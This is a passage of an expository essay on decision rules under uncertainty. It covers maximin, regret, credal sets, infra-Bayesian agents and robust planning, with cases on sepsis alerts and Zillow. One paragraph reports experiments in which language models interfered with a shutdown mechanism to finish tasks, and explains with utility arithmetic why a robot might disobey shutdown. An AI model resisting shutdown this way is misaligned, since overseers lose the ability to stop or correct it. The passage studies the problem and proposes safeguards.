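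The wins for simple rules are therefore weak evidence about optimisation in general. A simple rule is most likely to help when the record is short compared with the number of things to estimate, its built-in assumptions are roughly right, and the options are similar enough that a wrong choice does little harm. It is also useful when old data are misleading and the rule relies on recent data. With a long and relevant record, or large differences between options, the harm from its bias outweighs the benefit of its lower variance. People who are unsure which case they are in can test both methods, along with a regularised version of the complex one, on data from after the fitting period.

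### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This practice, called chain-of-thought reasoning, helps with mathematics, but *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proposes that it can hurt when a model has no sound basis for judging how reliable its steps are. The paper's example is a hospital with one ventilator and two patients with the same clinical profile. A few steps may help a model set out the ethical considerations, but after fifteen it may drift between them and give a less coherent answer.

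The mathematical argument comes from active inference, a theory that describes thinking as the reduction of a quantity called expected free energy. In Bogdan's version, each additional clue has a benefit, because the reasoner learns about the world, and a drawback, because she commits more firmly to a view of her own reliability. If she considers it likely enough that her reliability is extreme, the best policy is to stop after a limited number of clues. Under a further condition, this policy makes the same choices as take-the-best. The result depends on counting that commitment as a drawback, because an ordinary Bayesian who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence.

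Bogdan tested the prediction on five open-weight models and two frontier systems. Each model answered 45 questions five times under each of five conditions: no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 reasoning steps, and no limit on steps. This gave 7,875 answers. Some questions involved one-off forecasts, invented situations, moral dilemmas or unpredictable opponents, and others had definite answers. Bogdan registered the hypothesis and the standard for success before collecting the data.

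Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by an estimated 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), with no such loss on the questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

Registering the test in advance makes the result harder to dismiss as chance, and assigning the reasoning length at random helps isolate its effect. It is less certain that poorly founded confidence is the cause, because the two kinds of question may differ in other ways. Accuracy is also hard to define for a dilemma like the ventilator case, where people disagree about the right answer, so a grader who dislikes hedging could make long answers look worse. The same author developed the theory and ran the test. The effect was also weaker in the frontier systems,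 so it is risky to apply the 17-point figure to the strongest models.

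## Decision rules that do without a single probability distribution

Testing whether a simple rule beats an optimised one requires records of many similar decisions. Knight's manufacturer, deciding whether to enlarge his factory, has none. Suppose he can at least list three options and three ways the market might turn out, and can estimate his profit for each combination in millions of dollars.

| Act | Strong demand at home | Strong demand abroad | Slump |
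|---|---|---|---|
| A: build a large new factory | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| B: keep the old plant | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C: extend the old plant | 8 | 7 | −1 |

If the manufacturer gives each kind of strong demand a probability of 0.45 and the slump 0.10, A has the highest expected profit, at 7.0, against 4.8 for B and 6.65 for C. But the best choice depends heavily on the probability of a slump. If that probability is p and the other two scenarios share the rest equally, the expected profits are 10 − 30p for A, 5 − 2p for B and 7.5 − 8.5p for C. A is best if p is below about 0.12, C from there to about 0.38, and B above that. If he cannot say whether p is nearer 0.05 or 0.3, he may want a rule that doesn't require p. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, and they lead to different acts.

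### The best worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions around worst cases in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Under maximin, the version for profits, the manufacturer finds the lowest profit each act could bring and chooses the act with the highest of these. The lowest profits are −20, 3 and −1, so he keeps the old plant.

Maximin makes sense against an opponent who gains whatever the player loses, because such an opponent will try to bring about her worst case. A market has no such aim, so the main objection to the rule is that it is too cautious, since it uses only the worst number in each row of the table. If extending the plant earned 1,000 in either kind of boom and 2.9 in a slump, he would still have to keep the old plant for an extra 0.1 in the worst case. Maximin can also fail to rank the acts. If he adds a war in which he would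 lose 50 whatever he had done, all three acts have the same worst case.

### The smallest regret

Savage proposed a different rule in a 1951 review of Wald's work. It compares each act's profit with the best profit the manufacturer could have made in the same scenario. The best profits in the three scenarios are 10, 10 and 3, and an act's regret in each scenario is the amount by which its profit falls short of the best.

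| Act | Strong demand at home | Strong demand abroad | Slump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, he chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest, so he extends the plant. This rule works better when war is possible, because every act has zero regret if war occurs.

Its weakness is that options he would never take can change his choice. Suppose he could also convert the old plant to repair work, which would earn nothing in a boom and 6 in a slump. The best profit in a slump is now 6 instead of 3, so the largest regret for C rises to 7. The largest regret for B stays at 5, and for the repair business it is 10. He now switches from C to B and keeps the old plant. Someone whose shareholders will compare him with every rival might accept this, because he has to answer for the opportunities he missed.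 For anyone else, it is hard to see why the repair business should matter to the choice between B and C.

### Sets of probabilities

Both rules ignore probability, so they don't use anything the manufacturer may know about it. For example, he may be confident that the probability of a slump is between 0.05 and 0.3 and that the other two scenarios are equally likely. A set of distributions that represents such a belief is called a credal set. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) requires this set to be closed and convex, which means roughly that it includes its end points and every mixture of its members.

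An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. For a slump these are 0.05 and 0.3, and for no slump they are 0.7 and 0.95. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.75, and the 0.25 shortfall from 1 reflects what he does not know. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) explain in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* that a single distribution cannot distinguish ignorance from indifference. For example, a probability of 0.5 for drawing a black ball might come from counting the balls or from knowing nothing about them.

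In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler based a decision rule on credal sets. Under this rule, maximin expected utility, a person calculates each act's expected utility for every distribution in the set, takes the lowest, and chooses the act with the highest such minimum. In the manufacturer's case, a slump is bad for every act, so each act's expected utility is lowest when the probability of a slump is at its upper limit.

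| Upper limit on the probability of a slump | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.95 |
| 0.4 | −2.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

He extends the plant if the limit is 0.3 and keeps the old one if it is 0.4. The rule is the same as expected utility when the set contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin when it contains every possible distribution.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by this rule. Most of the conditions are also part of ordinary expected utility theory. The new one, certainty-independence, means that mixing two acts with the same sure payment never reverses a preference between them. In ordinary theory the same holds for mixtures with uncertain acts, but Gilboa and Schmeidler dropped that requirement because such mixtures can act as a hedge. A ticket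 on black from Ellsberg's urn could have zero chance of winning, and so could a ticket on yellow. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which to hold has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of balls.

The rule also explains the usual choices at the urn. A bet on red has a guaranteed chance of 1/3, against 0 for black. A bet on black or yellow has a guaranteed chance of 2/3, against 1/3 for red or yellow. Bewley's theory uses the same kind of set but ranks one option above another only if it does better in expectation under every distribution in the set. With an upper limit of 0.3, the manufacturer following Bewley's theory would reject B, since C has a higher expected profit throughout the range, but he could not rank A against C. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule always gives an answer, but only by treating the most pessimistic distribution as if it were the true one.

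Critics ask where the limits of the set come from, since a man who cannot name one probability may find it no easier to name two. But his choice changes when the upper limit passes about 0.38, so he only has to judge whether the probability of a slump could exceed that figure. This is easier than choosing between 0.10 and 0.12.

The rule can also make a person inconsistent over time. Suppose a player holds a ticket that pays if the ball is black or yellow, and could swap it for one that pays if the ball is red or yellow. Before the draw she prefers to keep her ticket, because its chance of winning is 2/3, while the other's could be as low as 1/3. She is then told only that the ball drawn is not yellow. If she applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in her set, the probability of black now lies between 0 and 2/3 and that of red between 1/3 and 1, so she would pay to swap. Since both tickets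 win if the ball is yellow, she knows before the draw that she will want to undo her decision in the only case where it makes a difference. This somewhat strengthens the Bayesian case for single probabilities, because a person with one prior who updates by Bayes' rule never has this problem.

### Training for the worst distribution

Machine-learning engineers use the same idea under the name distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training data, they choose a set of distributions, often those within some distance of the data, and look for the parameters θ that minimise

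the largest value of Risk(θ, Q) over all distributions Q in the set

The hospital's model for predicting heart disease had an error rate of 6.5% when a tenth of the patients were younger than sixty and 18.5% when nine-tenths were. Suppose a second model is wrong about 8% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, which gives error rates of 8.2% and 9.8% for the same two patient mixes. If the share of younger patients could be anywhere between a tenth and nine-tenths, an engineer using a robust decision rule picks the second model because its worst error rate is lower. She would pick the first if she were sure that younger patients would never exceed 20%, so her choice depends on the limits she sets, as the manufacturer's does.

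A large neural network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss on any group, so the robust objective has little left to improve. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that robust training across known groups raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only when they also used strong regularisation or stopped training early.

Engineers can build similar sets for decisions with several steps by allowing a range of probabilities for each transition between states and planning for the least favourable ones. Every such set covers only the changes its designers included. A set that varies only the patients' ages, for example, gives no protection against a new drug that changes how symptoms relate to heart disease.

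### Hypotheses that leave things out

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. While an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. Mathematically, it is a credal set containing every probability distribution that has the feature.

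Kosoy gave an example in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In an endless sequence of zeros and ones, a partial hypothesis specifies only that every second digit is zero. Suppose a player may bet $1 on each digit or sit out, and an opponent with a copy of her program sets the other digits. If she accepts the partial hypothesis and plans for the worst, she bets on the zeros, sits out the rest and wins $1 every two rounds. A Bayesian player also assigns probabilities to the other digits. Whenever she favours one value enough to bet on it, the opponent can run her program, see which value she favours and choose the opposite. None of the hypotheses she can compute describes him correctly, because he repeats her computation and reverses the result.

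Opponents this well informed are rare, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever learners face other learners. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and if Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

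Infra-Bayesianism does not remove the need for a true hypothesis. It needs one that is true as far as it goes, which is much less to ask than a complete description. In return, the agent gets a weaker guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak study "robust bandits", in which an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for the arm being played. They define

regret = T × V* − expected total reward

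where V* is the most that a player could guarantee herself in each round if she knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. For hypotheses that place linear constraints on average outcomes, they give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T, even if the adversary changes the distribution every round. This does not contradict the lower bound of Besbes and colleagues, because their benchmark knows the best arm in each round, while V* counts only what a player can guarantee. If an arm's average reward may be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, earning 0.4 from it can count as success.

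In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner starts with a narrow estimate of what the adversary can do and picks the arm with the highest guaranteed reward under that estimate. It plays the arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the estimate, the learner widens the estimate to include it. The learner may never discover some of the adversary's powers, but it isn't harmed by powers the adversary never uses.

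The full algorithm runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so most computer scientists would not expect a fast method for them. Their example of a tractable problem is far simpler than the environments for which Kosoy and Appel designed the theory. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) explores hypotheses that are even more partial, including some that assign one recommended action to each situation and make no prediction about the results of any other action.

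### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent for small decision problems. When they gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner in four bandit problems.

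The agent's method of updating would also repair the player's inconsistency at the urn. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned there. Suppose the urn holds k black balls and 60 − k yellow ones. After the player learns that the ball is not yellow, she still counts the (60 − k)/90 that both tickets would have earned from a yellow ball. The ticket on black or yellow is then worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90 = 60/90, whatever k is. The ticket on red or yellow is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which can fall as low as 30/90, when k is 60. She therefore keeps her original ticket, as she had planned. Some people will find this odd, because her choice still depends on what a yellow ball would have paid after she knows the ball isn't yellow.

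In another test, Aryal and colleagues used a bandit in which not learning is the right response. Arm 1 pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents per round. It stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 pays more for a long time, since the mechanism might be making arm 1 look attractive before lowering its reward.

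The agent's worst regret against the better arm is 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for an agent committed to arm 1. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2. Refusing to learn is also right only if past results don't help predict future ones. If the probabilities stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would give up an average of $300 over 1,000 rounds.

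In a third experiment, the agent has more to gain from caution. One arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing $1,000 (1%, judging from the reported regrets). The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead plans for the worse of the two kinds of world.

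| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian rows are for agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling did about as badly with the mistaken prior. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster without needing an estimate of how common risky worlds were, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

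How strongly this counts against Bayesian methods depends on how likely such a mistaken prior is. Choosing the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 a pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian who looked one pull ahead would avoid it if she thought a risky world more than 4% likely. She would still avoid it if her prior gave a risky world a 5% probability when the correct figure was 99%. The infra-Bayesian agent escaped the trap because the designers had included risky worlds among its hypotheses.

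Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor's guess about the agent's choice affects the payoffs. One box always holds $1. A second, closed box holds $10 if the predictor guessed that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. With a predictor of accuracy a, taking only the closed box earns 10a on average and taking both earns 11 − 10a, so taking only the closed box is better if a is above 0.55. The agent chose accordingly, but it started with the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The implementation handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

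### Uncertain robots and absolute priorities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI systems need to do more than maximise one known utility function. They study a game in which a robot tries to serve a human whose utilities it has to learn. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the human decide.

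Benavoli and colleagues prove that when humans are imperfectly rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. Suppose a robot thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking her has an expected value of 2. Asking her first is worth 6 if she allows only good actions, and still worth 3 if she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 expects to lose 3 by asking the same fallible human.

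To train language models, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and usually make them pick one, even when they find the two impossible to compare. They may then pick differently on different days, which makes them look irrational to the robot and gives it less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be allowed incomplete preferences, as in Bewley's theory, so that they can decline to rank two options.

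Benavoli and colleagues' third argument is about shutting a system down. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Suppose obeying a shutdown instruction is worth 1,000 and a finished task is worth 1. A robot that adds up its utilities will disobey if doing so lets it finish 1,001 tasks. Raising the 1,000 only raises the number of tasks needed. This is because ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property that enough of a small good always outweighs a large one. They propose using lexicographic utilities instead, so that the robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

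The first argument is compatible with a single probability distribution, since the robot in the example has one. The other two depart from ordinary expected utility. Lexicographic priority has a drawback when outcomes are uncertain, because exact ties are rare. If one plan has a one-in-a-billion higher chance than another of missing a shutdown instruction, the robot must reject it, however useful it is. Designers could treat very small differences as ties, but they would have to choose a threshold, much as the manufacturer has to choose his upper limit.

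### Starting from a plan

Researchers at RAND developed a less formal approach for public policy, where people often disagree about the model and the goals as well as the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this situation deep uncertainty. They look for a robust strategy rather than the best one for the most likely future. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of different groups.

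The usual analysis first seeks agreement on assumptions and then calculates a decision. Lempert (2015) describes Robust Decision Making as running the analysis "backwards" from a proposed strategy:

1. The people involved list the actions available, the uncertainties outside their control, the ways these might interact and the standards for judging results.
2. A computer tries each proposed strategy in hundreds to millions of possible futures.
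3. Analysts look for the conditions in which a strategy does badly.
4. They change the strategy to reduce those weaknesses, often by planning how to respond to later information, and test it again.

The 2003 book applies the method to economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. The team first tested fixed strategies, such as "Stay the Course" and "Crash Effort", but none was robust. They next tried strategies that set environmental targets and adjusted the effort over time. The most promising one had a "safety valve", which *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes as a mechanism for reducing emissions without letting the reductions become too expensive. The team then searched for the futures in which this strategy did worst, and compared its expected regret there with that of the best alternative.

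Analysts can assign probabilities without noticing when they choose which scenarios to include. The manufacturer's plan to build fails in one scenario out of three. If an analyst splits the slump into ten scenarios, the same plan fails in ten out of twelve. Analysts who report only the share of scenarios in which a plan succeeds are in effect treating every scenario as equally likely. It is safer to report the conditions under which the plan fails and let the people responsible judge how plausible those conditions are.

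### Leaving a way out

For the manufacturer, working backwards means starting with the new factory, noticing that it loses money only in a slump, and looking for a way to limit that loss. Suppose the builder will sell him the right to cancel halfway for a fee of 1. After the fee, the new plan earns 9 in either boom and 0 in a slump. Its expected profit is 9 − 9p, so the right is worth the fee if a slump is more than about 5% likely. If p is 0.10, the new plan has the highest expected profit, 8.1, and the smallest maximum regret, 3. It also ranks first under maximin expected utility with either upper limit. Adding this option settles most of the disagreement between the rules, since the old plant now ranks first only under maximin.

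Planners have developed methods based on this idea. The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* covers adaptive pathways, in which a plan sets out later choices and the signs that should trigger them, and engineering options analysis, which estimates the value of flexibility in a design. The long-term plan for London's flood defences uses adaptive pathways, leaving the choice of a future barrier open while officials monitor the sea level. However, flexibility usually requires giving something up, and some opportunities disappear while people wait.

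Kay and King rely more on stories than on tables. They advise decision-makers to begin by asking "What is going on here?" and then to develop a reference narrative, an account of how they realistically expect their plans to work out. Kay and King define risk as the possibility that events will depart from this narrative. A family's reference narrative might be that both parents keep their jobs and pay off the house. The family can then ask what would disrupt this plan, and hold savings or buy insurance that would let it continue. Kay and King want others to challenge the narrative, because its author may be attached to it.

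The history of the biotechnology industry shows why reference narratives need to be challenged. *Measuring Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Ellsaesser and Fioretti, 2022) draws on a study of consultants' reports from 1986 to 1993. Until 1989 most biotechnology companies expected to grow into large drug makers and saw their alliances with pharmaceutical companies as temporary. In 1990 they realised that many of the contracts contained "poison pills" designed to squeeze their knowledge and profits. The number of causal links in the industry's account of itself fell sharply that year, and by 1991 the companies had settled on a new account in which they stayed small and specialised in research. They had confidently followed the old narrative for years, although it left out their partners' intentions. People can use a reference narrative to detect that something has gone wrong, but only once events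 contradict it clearly enough for them to notice.

### A fourth scenario

Suppose the manufacturer keeps the old plant because maximin guarantees him a profit of 3. A year later, inspectors find that the building is unsafe and close it, a scenario nobody had listed. He loses 15. He would have lost 12 if he had extended the plant and earned 9 if he had built the new factory. The guarantee covered only the three scenarios in the table, and the option that was most cautious under those scenarios had the worst result under this one.

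Expected utility, maximin, minimax regret and maximin expected utility all need a profit for each act in each scenario, so none could have taken the closure into account. Ellsaesser and Fioretti describe expected utility as a "hollow shell" when people cannot formulate the alternatives. Distributionally robust training has the same limit, because it protects against an unforeseen cause only if the effect on the data resembles one of the distributions in the set.

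A partial hypothesis can do better, because it can hold in scenarios nobody has imagined. Suppose the new factory costs 25 million and the manufacturer believes he could always shut it at once and sell the site for at least 5 million. If he is right, he cannot lose more than 20 million, whatever happens. Infra-Bayesian reasoning can use such a limit without a list of the events it covers. But his belief might be wrong in an event he has overlooked, such as an explosion that leaves him liable for damage to the neighbours.

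Robust Decision Making can help if the analysts test for effects as well as causes. For example, a test that removes the old plant for a year would have revealed the danger even if no one had thought of inspectors, and it would also cover a fire or a flood. Lempert and colleagues hope that a large enough collection of futures will contain one close to whatever happens, even if it is a surprise. They also tested their safety-valve strategy on a set of "surprising" futures, but someone still had to think of those futures.

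Flexibility helps in the same way, as long as it isn't tied to a specific event. Fire insurance pays nothing when inspectors close a building, but cash in the bank would let the manufacturer rent other premises whatever the reason he lost the old ones. A reference narrative that included "we can go on using the old plant" might have prompted him to keep some cash, though he could not have worked out how much to keep from either the narrative or the general value of flexibility.

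## How learned systems and people cope when conditions change

The manufacturer's table had no column for inspectors closing his old plant. A model trained on the accounts of a thousand other factories might have learned nothing about such a closure either. Several writers think people cope better than learned systems with such events, because learned systems draw on past data, which do not contain truly new situations. In their view, people can form a theory about something that has never happened and test it by acting.

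### The argument from novelty

In 2020, Kay and King made a version of this argument in their case for human judgment. They expect past records to be a poor guide to new situations because economies keep changing. They grant that computers are better at puzzles, but say that "few real problems have the character of mathematical puzzles" (quoted in Equity Mates, 2021). For other problems, they trust people's narratives and believe evolution equipped people to reason this way. Frommelt (2023), in *Book Review*, replies that human judgment has its own biases, and that people who try hard to avoid a risk may gain only a false sense of security.

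Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people form theories that direct them to new data, rather than learning mainly by absorbing patterns. A language model learns which words tend to occur together. By their estimate, the largest models of early 2024 had trained on some 13 trillion tokens (roughly, words), which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read aloud without a break. A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, and Felin and Holweg base their conclusion on how much children do with so little.

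Felin and Holweg use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for believing something that the existing data do not support. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin agreed. Otto Lilienthal died testing a glider in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who matched belief to evidence would have given up. The Wrights instead divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They built a wind tunnel and found that Lilienthal's figures overstated lift. Felin and Holweg say that a language model cannot work this way, because it does not reason and cannot go beyond what its training text contains.

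In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) are more guarded. They accept that AI helps entrepreneurs with prediction, and ask whether it also helps with Knightian uncertainty, which they divide into four connected problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. Roughly, these mean that a founder knows too little, the outcome is still open, people keep creating new things, and rivals react to the founder and to each other's reactions. They argue that AI can do only so much with these problems because parts of them are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach the result faster than letting the process run.

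### The Wright brothers' evidence

The history of flight supports Felin and Holweg less than they suggest. The experts who declared flight impossible were also people, and LeConte had a theory, that weight was what mattered, but it did not help him.

It is also doubtful that the Wrights had to believe anything against the evidence. Suppose an inventor gives herself a 2% chance of building an aeroplane for $1,000, and success would be worth $1 million. Her expected gain is 0.02 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $19,000, so she can think she will probably fail and still have good reason to try. But she does need ideas, such as separating lift from steering or testing small wings in a tunnel. Bayes' rule doesn't supply such ideas, so Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger on where new hypotheses come from than on how strongly to believe them.

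Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the example because the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell beforehand whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. Lilienthal believed in flight as firmly as the Wrights did. For every stubborn inventor in the history books, there may be hundreds who were wrong. Entrepreneurs can also test only the possibilities that have occurred to them. *Why we need normative theories of entrepreneurial learning* objects that a theory that treats entrepreneurs as scientists reduces uncertainty to risk and ignores unknown unknowns.

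Computational irreducibility gives people no advantage over machines. If no calculation can predict how a dozen rivals will react to one another, a founder cannot work it out in her head. She may do well without predicting, by trying something small and watching what happens, but then the question is whether a machine could do the same.

### Machines that propose and test

Critics of the argument from novelty have three main replies. One is that learned systems can recombine what they have learned. A model trained on texts about birds, bicycles and wind tunnels can suggest a combination that appears in none of them. In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh expect AI to help people under radical uncertainty by combining ideas into new alternatives, modelling scenarios and speeding up experiments.

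Learned systems can also experiment. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and ran two known chemical reactions. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, which contradicts Felin and Holweg's claim that such models cannot solve new problems.

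But a system that finds a new mathematical result is still working in a small world. A checker can tell within seconds or hours whether a proof or a program works, so the system can try thousands of ideas that fail. An entrepreneur may wait a year to find out whether one idea was any good.

Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a commentary on an article by Townsend and colleagues, hold that the concept itself needs revising. Two of them, Stratos Ramoglou and Yanto Chandra, have since developed a separate view with Qian Jin. In *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination?*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, the three accept that machines are creative and think this makes uncertainty worse. They imagine an entrepreneur whose AI system finds a gap in the market for a health supplement. The data on consumers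 and competitors all seem to fit, and she spends her savings and a year on a product that nobody wants. When ideas take almost no effort to produce, most of the work is rejecting bad ones. Ramoglou, Chandra and Jin propose that machines expand the list of ideas and people cut it down with heuristics, because they believe people have a more realistic sense of what is possible.

Felin and Holweg deny that machines can produce real novelty, while Ramoglou and his co-authors say machines produce too much of it. If the second view is right, people's advantage lies in judgment rather than imagination. Ramoglou and his co-authors give reasons to expect that advantage and suggest experiments that could measure it, but they have not measured it themselves.

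The third reply is that engineers can update a learned system when the world changes. How well updates work and how badly systems perform without them are practical questions.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It fitted the model to about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays.

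Wong's team measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but at Michigan the figure was 63%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

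The change of hospital and the passing years may have contributed to the difference between Epic's results and those of Wong's team, but the two groups also measured different things. Epic's developers identified sepsis partly from billing codes, whereas Wong's team used clinical criteria and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The timing matters because the model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the model looked accurate when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but was barely better than chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection. The model could have had this weakness from the beginning, even in the hospitals where Epic built it.

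The pandemic gives clearer evidence of a changed process. Wong and colleagues counted the model's sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals in the weeks before and after their first Covid-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. The timing leaves little doubt that the new disease caused the increase. However, the researchers counted alerts rather than errors, and some of the alerts may have been right because severe Covid-19 can cause sepsis.

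### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It used its price estimates to make quick offers, renovated the houses and sold them a few months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then reduced the stated value of the houses it held by $304 million and announced it would close the house-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce. The business lost $881 million that year. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

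House prices across the country did not fall in 2021, but their growth slowed from about 2% a month in early summer to 1% or less in the autumn. If a company pays $400,000 for a house and sells it four months later, it will get about $433,000 if prices rise 2% a month, but only about $416,000 if they rise 1%. After repairs and selling costs, that $17,000 difference can easily turn a small profit into a loss. A forecast that extended the early-summer trend into the autumn would have overestimated the sale price in this way.

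But Zillow had other problems. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had raised offers above the pricing system's figures to buy more houses and catch up with a rival, Opendoor. A shortage of builders also meant that the company held unfinished houses for longer. And owners knew more about their homes than Zillow did, so they were most likely to accept offers that were too high, which would have cost the company money even in a steady market.

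Comparing Zillow with Opendoor helps to separate these causes, because both faced the same slowdown. Opendoor bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, which suggests that the change in the market alone was not enough to ruin a company in this business. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when mortgage rates rose steeply. That loss is better evidence of the harm a changed market can do than Zillow's loss in 2021.

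### Networks that stop learning

A neural network that is repeatedly updated can lose its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of small tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as one animal from another. Every task used a new pair, so the network didn't need to remember the old ones. With standard training, accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about as good as a much simpler linear model. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but gets worse at the old ones.

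In another of their experiments, a network had to recognise more and more categories of picture, up to a hundred. By the end, it was about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. They traced the problem partly to units that had stopped responding and to connections that had grown very large. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a tiny share of the least useful units with new random ones, and networks trained this way went on learning.

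Later work suggests that loss of plasticity is treatable. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2024 that it has several independent causes. Fixing any one cause was not always enough, but combining two standard techniques, as many large models already do, worked well on a range of changing tasks. One technique rescales the signals inside the network, and the other keeps the connection weights small.

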